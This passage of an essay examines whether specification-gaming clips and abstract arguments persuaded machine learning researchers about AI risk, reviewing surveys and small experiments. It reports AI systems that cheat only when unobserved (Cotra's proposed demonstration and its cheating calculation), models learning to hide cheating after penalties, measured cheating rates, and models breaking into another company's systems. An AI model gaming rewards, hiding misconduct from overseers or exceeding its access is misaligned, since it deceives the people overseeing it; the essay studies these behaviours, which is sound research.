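In the same 2023 interview, Cotra described to 80,000 Hours a demonstration that would come closer to her worry. In it, an AI system acts in a simple environment full of buttons and levers, and an overseer who understands the environment less well gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The AI knows about trapdoors and secret passages that the overseer can't see. At first, the overseer accidentally rewards it for cheating, then notices and punishes it. The AI stops cheating until it gets a new opportunity that the overseer couldn't stop, and then it cheats again.

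The period of good behavior is the important part, because it has two possible explanations. The AI may have learned not to cheat, or it may have learned not to get caught. To see how they differ, suppose that successful cheating earns 1 extra point, getting caught costs 10, and $q$ is the chance of getting caught. An AI that only wants points will cheat whenever:

$$(1-q) - 10q > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

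This AI behaves just like an honest one when the overseer catches half of all attempts, but only the honest one keeps behaving well if a new passage opens where the overseer can't see anything.

Cotra contrasted this with a game from Shah and colleagues' paper, in which an agent earns points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step games, it kept favoring shields over apples even after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this. Cotra considered it a real failure but not a strategic one, because the agent was blindly applying a habit. More varied training can remove a habit, but it might only teach a strategic system more about when cheating is safe.

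Cotra thought people would find her demonstration troubling, though she warned that some versions "just aren't scary for the right reasons". For instance, if researchers told an AI to wait for its chance and then cheat, the result might look frightening but would show only that the AI follows instructions.

OpenAI has since observed part of this pattern in real training, where penalizing a model for visible cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. This resembles Cotra's demonstration up to the punishment, but lacks the long period of good behavior before a new opportunity to cheat.

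A demonstration like Cotra's also lacks one of the boat's advantages. OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected the boat to circle, so nobody could say they had arranged it. Researchers who want to show strategic deception usually have to create the opportunity for it themselves, and a skeptic can object that they created the result too.

### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would be an experiment on machine learning researchers. One group would watch the boat race, another would watch CoinRun, a third would read an abstract argument, and a fourth would see nothing. All would then say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how hard it would be to prevent, and whether better reward functions would be enough. If the group that watched the boat race thought the problem was smaller or easier to solve than the group that saw nothing did, the clip would have trivialized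 it.

This wouldn't need an enormous sample. With 200 people per group, and about half of them saying that better reward functions would be enough, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

A gap of 15 percentage points would then be hard to explain by chance. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the available evidence is individual reactions.

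Irpan was annoyed when OpenAI published its post about the boat race, because he found the point "blindingly obvious" and thought OpenAI was making too much of it. He later admitted "begrudgingly" that the post was good. He was also sick of stories about paperclip optimizers, which he thought were too speculative when real examples "happen all the time". The concrete cases made the problem look more ordinary to him, but they also seemed a better reason to take it seriously than the abstract stories did.

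Shane is the clearest case of someone using the examples to play down the idea that AI might turn against people, but she was still warning her audience about AI. Ng, LeCun, Brooks and Etzioni had all dismissed the risk before OpenAI published the boat race example, so that example can't have made them skeptical.

Even if a survey found that many researchers think of AI risk as a stupid machine following bad instructions, it would be hard to single out the clips as the cause. The paperclip maximizer can give the same impression, and DeepMind's post on specification gaming opens with the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

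## Whether concrete failures persuaded researchers more than abstract arguments did

The experiment that would show whether the clips trivialized the problem could, with a few changes, also test whether they persuade researchers better than abstract arguments do. Krakovna's list would replace CoinRun, and the researchers would say how worried they are before and after. A year later, somebody would check whether any of them had started working on safety, since people often agree with an argument without acting on it.

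Nobody seems to have run this version either, although it would be feasible. Suppose that 5 percent of the researchers who see nothing take up safety work within a year, compared with 10 percent of those who see the clip. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about this many people:

$$n = \frac{(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90) \times 2.8^2}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

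Four groups of that size would total about 1,700 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, so a sample this large is feasible. Nobody has run the test yet, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns written or spoken arguments rather than clips.

### Arguments without demonstrations

The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, read one of four short texts chosen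 at random, and then rated the statements again.

One text was an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell explains why a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could be dangerous. Another was a warning about new technologies by computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI models, served as a control because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

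Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no significant effect of any text. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Before the reading, answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If two groups of 22 differ only by chance, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

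$$1.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{22}} \approx 0.36$$

A difference between two texts would have been detectable only if one left its readers at least about 0.7 points less skeptical than the other. That is a lot, since the typical academic and the typical safety researcher in the sample were 1.7 points apart on this statement. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of about 0.45 points would be detectable, but few people change their minds that much after reading for less than five minutes.

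None of the texts demonstrated specification gaming, so the experiment can't show whether a clip of it would have been more persuasive. Some of the participants' comments suggest that it might have been. One complained of a text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extrapolating from past progress. A clip of a boat race would address the first complaint but not the second, because predicting dangerous AI from a boat race is also extrapolation.

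Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. Sixty-three percent of all respondents, and 70 percent of academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. About 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well. (In the abstract, Field reports that only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) A third of respondents knew at most the name of the alignment problem, which is the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

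People who knew less about instrumental convergence were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But the correlation was only $-0.23$, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

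If unfamiliarity does matter, an argument should have the most effect on people who haven't heard it before. A survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026 found this pattern. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, then discussed objections with the Harvard physics lecturer Greg Kestin and the audience for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who considered themselves experts,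 none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

This is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was ten times as worried beforehand as the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey. There was no control group, people answered the same questions before and right after the talk, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Still, the event shows that an audience's views can shift after hearing an argument, at least for an evening.

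### What researchers liked to read

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from those with papers at three major machine learning conferences. Everyone received the introductions in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

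The table shows the order in which researchers received the items and the tiers into which Gates and Burns sorted the ratings, where tier 1 is the highest. Russell and Bowman shared first place in the order. Gates and Burns didn't place Christiano in a tier for agreement.

| Introduction | Order | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, on how future AI may differ in kind | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
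| Vael Gates, on what AI researchers think about the risk | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Paul Christiano, on current alignment research | 5 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
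| Joe Carlsmith, on AI that seeks power | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for people in their own field. They wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Many of their comments resembled the complaints that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had tried to answer in 2016.

Small differences in the ranking are unreliable. Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study calculated that a gap at least this large would arise about 29 percent of the time if researchers liked both equally. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is probably more reliable.

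The bigger problem is that Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. A researcher can like an article, agree with it and learn from it without becoming more worried about AI. Steinhardt's posts, for example, barely discuss alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause extinction. An article on an unrelated topic could have won. Several readers of the study suspected that the researchers objected to the conclusion more than to its presentation.

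But the runner-up, Gates's talk, doesn't fit that suspicion, because it is about alignment and catastrophic risk from beginning to end. It may have done well partly because it reports what about 100 other AI researchers said, including their objections, so the audience heard from colleagues as well as from someone trying to persuade them.

The ratings support the style Amodei recommended. But none of the eight introductions was a clip or a list of recorded failures, so the ratings don't show that a video of a failing system is more persuasive than a well-written argument.

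### What happened in conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety, mostly other doctoral students. Some conversations were long, and others were brief chats at a poster. He reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) that people took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network. Extinction often came up anyway after about half an hour, and by then it was less of an obstacle.

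A technical opening doesn't have to include a demonstration. One of Hobbhahn's simplest pitches argued from a trend, asking people to consider how good the language model GPT-3 was, imagine a similar system ten years later, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it. Detailed general accounts of how deep learning could go wrong, by Cotra and by the researcher Richard Ngo, also usually worked well for him, although Gates and Burns's readers had rated an essay by Cotra near the bottom. Perhaps the argument works better when the listener can interrupt. Hobbhahn may also have had a friendlier audience, or may have overestimated his own success.

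He found that academics took papers more seriously than blog posts, and one of the three papers he recommends is Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. So it was still useful in this kind of conversation six years after it appeared. The boat example was published as a company blog post.

Agreement rarely led people to change their research. Many doctoral students asked how they could contribute, but they often wanted to describe their existing topic as safety research instead of choosing a new one. Hobbhahn admits he did this himself. He doesn't blame the students, because they need publications and changing fields is risky.

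In a later comment on his post, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive, but that probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did. By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so the figure isn't an estimate for machine learning researchers. The message he found "quite intuitively scary" was that people are building something smarter than themselves and don't know how to control it. People can understand that message without seeing a demonstration such as the boat race.

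The best evidence that abstract arguments can affect researchers comes from the interviews behind Gates's talk. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom came from lists of submissions to two major conferences. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

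Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. When Gates contacted the participants again five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

These are high numbers for a single conversation, although "a lasting effect" could mean anything from a new worry to a clearer idea of why the worry is wrong. Participants described their own beliefs to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. The interviews were also long and one-on-one, which might have mattered more than Gates's arguments. Still, a hypothetical about an executive was enough to hold many researchers' attention, and some of them acted on it.

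The interviews also contain some evidence in favor of demonstrations. Some researchers who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Others raised objections that the clips address fairly directly, for example that designers will choose a harmless objective or that testing will catch any failure.

The researchers' specialties offer another hint. When Gates grouped people by how they described their own work, more than 60 percent of those in reinforcement learning accepted the first argument at some point, compared with less than half of those in computer vision or language processing. People in reinforcement learning are the most likely to have watched an agent exploit a reward they wrote themselves, which may be more convincing than a clip of somebody else's agent. But the pattern is fragile, because the groups were small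 and a second way of classifying the same people by specialty often didn't match the first. Reinforcement learning researchers also regularly think about agents and goals, so the argument may just be more familiar to them.

### Opinion across the field since 2016

Surveys can show whether opinion changed while the clips were spreading, but not what persuaded anyone. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who published at major AI conferences and asked them about one argument for AI risk.

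The argument in the survey is the passage from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* that Muehlhauser used against LeCun, which concludes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It describes specification gaming abstractly, using a genie and King Midas where a later writer might have used the boat. The survey asks whether the argument points at an important problem and how valuable it is to work on that problem today.

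The first column of results comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the second from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which received 738 responses.

| What researchers said | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% |
| It is at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI | about one third | 60% |
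| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |
| Probability that human-level AI turns out extremely badly (median) | 5% | 5% |

About two thirds of researchers accepted the importance of Russell's problem before OpenAI's boat race clip, published at the very end of 2016, could have had much influence. Public dismissals by LeCun, Ng and others were a poor guide to opinion in the field. Most researchers needed more convincing that anyone should work on the problem now than that it was real.

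Support for working on it grew a lot over the next six years, as one would expect if the clips and *Concrete Problems* had done what Amodei hoped. The median estimate of the danger didn't change over that period. In the 2023 round, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5 percent, unchanged from 2022. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent while many individual answers shift. But these figures don't suggest that a large part of the field came to expect a catastrophe.

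Part of the growth may come from new people instead of changed minds. Machine learning expanded quickly in these years, and a reanalysis of the 2022 data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, found more concern among researchers with five years of experience or less. Suppose that junior researchers are 20 percentage points more likely to support safety research than senior ones, and that their share of the field rises from 40 to 70 percent. Overall support then rises even if nobody changes their mind:

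$$(0.70 - 0.40) \times 20 = 6\ \text{percentage points}$$

That would explain less than a third of the rise from 49 to 69 percent. Comparing the same people's answers over time would be better. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed an earlier round, but its summary of the results doesn't show their answers separately.

The answers also depend on wording and chance. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group about the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and another about the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The median for the second question was 10 percent, twice the median for the first, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the framing of the questions and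 AI Impacts' funding from groups sympathetic to effective altruism had biased the results toward alarm. Only 17 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 responded. These problems affect the measured level of concern more than the measured change over time, because most questions were identical in both rounds.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that she had run another round in 2024 and that its results were still to come. Newer results would be especially useful because the language models that planned exploits in plain English appeared only after the 2023 round.

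### What psychologists know about vivid examples

The plan to persuade researchers with clips depended on people responding more strongly to a concrete case than to a general claim. Psychologists have had trouble confirming that they do. Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed experiments on whether vivid information is more persuasive than dull information and found much less evidence for this than common sense suggests.

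Later researchers compared the persuasiveness of statistics with that of stories about individual cases. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) combined such experiments in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* and found that statistics had more effect on what people believed, while stories had more effect on what they intended to do. In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that statistics were more persuasive overall, but that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for instance because the subject was a severe threat or their own health.

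The clip of a circling boat is a story about an individual case, but it hardly stirs anyone's emotions. If these results carry over, a clip should change researchers' beliefs less than a measured rate of cheating, such as the ones METR has published for OpenAI's o3. In 2016, researchers had clips and arguments but no statistics on how often AI systems gamed their objectives.

The meta-analyses are of limited use here, because an abstract argument for AI risk isn't a statistic and none of their comparisons tests a recorded failure against a thought experiment. Most of the experiments also tested members of the public or students on everyday subjects such as health. Researchers judge evidence in their own field professionally, and they know that a single case can refute a general claim without showing how common the problem is. The boat example should therefore be quite persuasive to a researcher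 who thinks that rewards generally work as intended, and much less so to one who wants to know how dangerous AI will be.

A poll of the American public comes closer to the right design. In *What Happens if You Present 500 People with an Argument that AI Is Risky?*, Grace and Young (2024) asked about 500 people how likely AI is to cause extinction or disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven texts, including a control, and asked again. They described the poll as small and scrappy. Somebody could repeat it with machine learning researchers and replace one of the texts with a description of the boat race.

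Including the usual replies would also be important. A commenter on the poll at AI Impacts' blog was embarrassed that adding counterarguments "so dramatically reverses the sign" of the effect. Researchers are likely to think of counterarguments themselves. An obvious reply to a clip is that somebody should just fix the reward, and a listener satisfied with that may end up less worried than before.

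### Other reasons for researchers to change their minds

AI improved enormously after 2016, and that may have done more to persuade researchers than any clip or argument. It also addressed the doubt that AGI was near, which the clips couldn't. In the 2016 survey, 74 researchers described the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI. The most common answer, from 13, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Only five said that people wrongly expect AI to go outside its programming, the misunderstanding that a clip of an agent doing exactly what its reward encourages would clear up.

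Doubts about timing still mattered in 2022. Gates's interviewees were more likely to accept the two arguments if they thought humanity would eventually build AGI, and 22 percent thought it never would. Hobbhahn believed that academics were much more likely to take safety seriously if they expected AI to transform the world soon. He also found the subject much easier to discuss than three years earlier. He thought one reason was that AI had become good enough for people to imagine the danger, although he had also become more senior and better at explaining the risks.

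AI progress is a less convincing explanation for the change between 2016 and the summer of 2022. Support for more safety research rose by 20 points, but researchers' forecasts barely moved. In 2016 they gave even odds of AI that outperforms people at every task by 2061, and in 2022 they gave the same odds for 2059. Something besides a sense of urgency must have contributed to the rise in support, and the case that the clips and *Concrete Problems* persuaded researchers is strongest for this period.

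Many things other than specification-gaming demonstrations could explain researchers' support for safety research. AI Impacts' definition of safety research includes making algorithms easier to interpret, which researchers might support because of biased or unreliable products already in use. Safety had also become a more respectable career, with its own jobs, papers and senior figures. The surveys don't separate these causes.

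The case for AI progress became much stronger after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. FAR.AI, a safety organization run by Adam Gleave, held its first alignment workshop a few months later. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave describes an "explosion of interest" in the subject since then and reports that more than 300 people came to the workshop in December 2025. He also says that AI-assisted crime, deception and other concrete harms became more visible that year. Better models produce more alarming failures, so it is hard to say whether people since ChatGPT's release have been reacting to AI's capabilities or to its failures.

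The author's status probably matters too. Gates and Burns told their participants who had written each piece, and the participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. One reader of the study proposed swapping the names, so that researchers would read Cotra's essay as the work of a respected colleague. Gates agreed that status was important but didn't expect to have the resources to test it. In Field's experiment, the text that people found most convincing was by Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell's text contains no recorded failures, and its main argument is as abstract as Bostrom's.

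OpenAI's boat demonstration may also have owed some of its influence to who presented it. It came from a well-known laboratory, and one of its presenters was a machine learning researcher with a record of ordinary technical work. Researchers might have received the same clip less favorably from a philosopher. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is one sentence long and gives no argument or example, so if it changed any researcher's mind, it did so mainly because of who signed it.

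In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Ten years earlier, Conn had watched researchers at White House events insist on talking only about short-term issues. The letter shows that concern about where AI is heading is now common among people who build it, though the signers aren't a random sample, and many employees joined AI companies because they were already worried about safety.

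The letter's subject, AI that helps to develop better AI, suggests that many signers were responding to the pace of progress. They have also had an unusually close view of models that cheat on their tests, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same month as the letter. The signatures don't show which of these mattered, or whether some signers had been convinced years earlier by a book, a colleague or the boat-racing demonstration.
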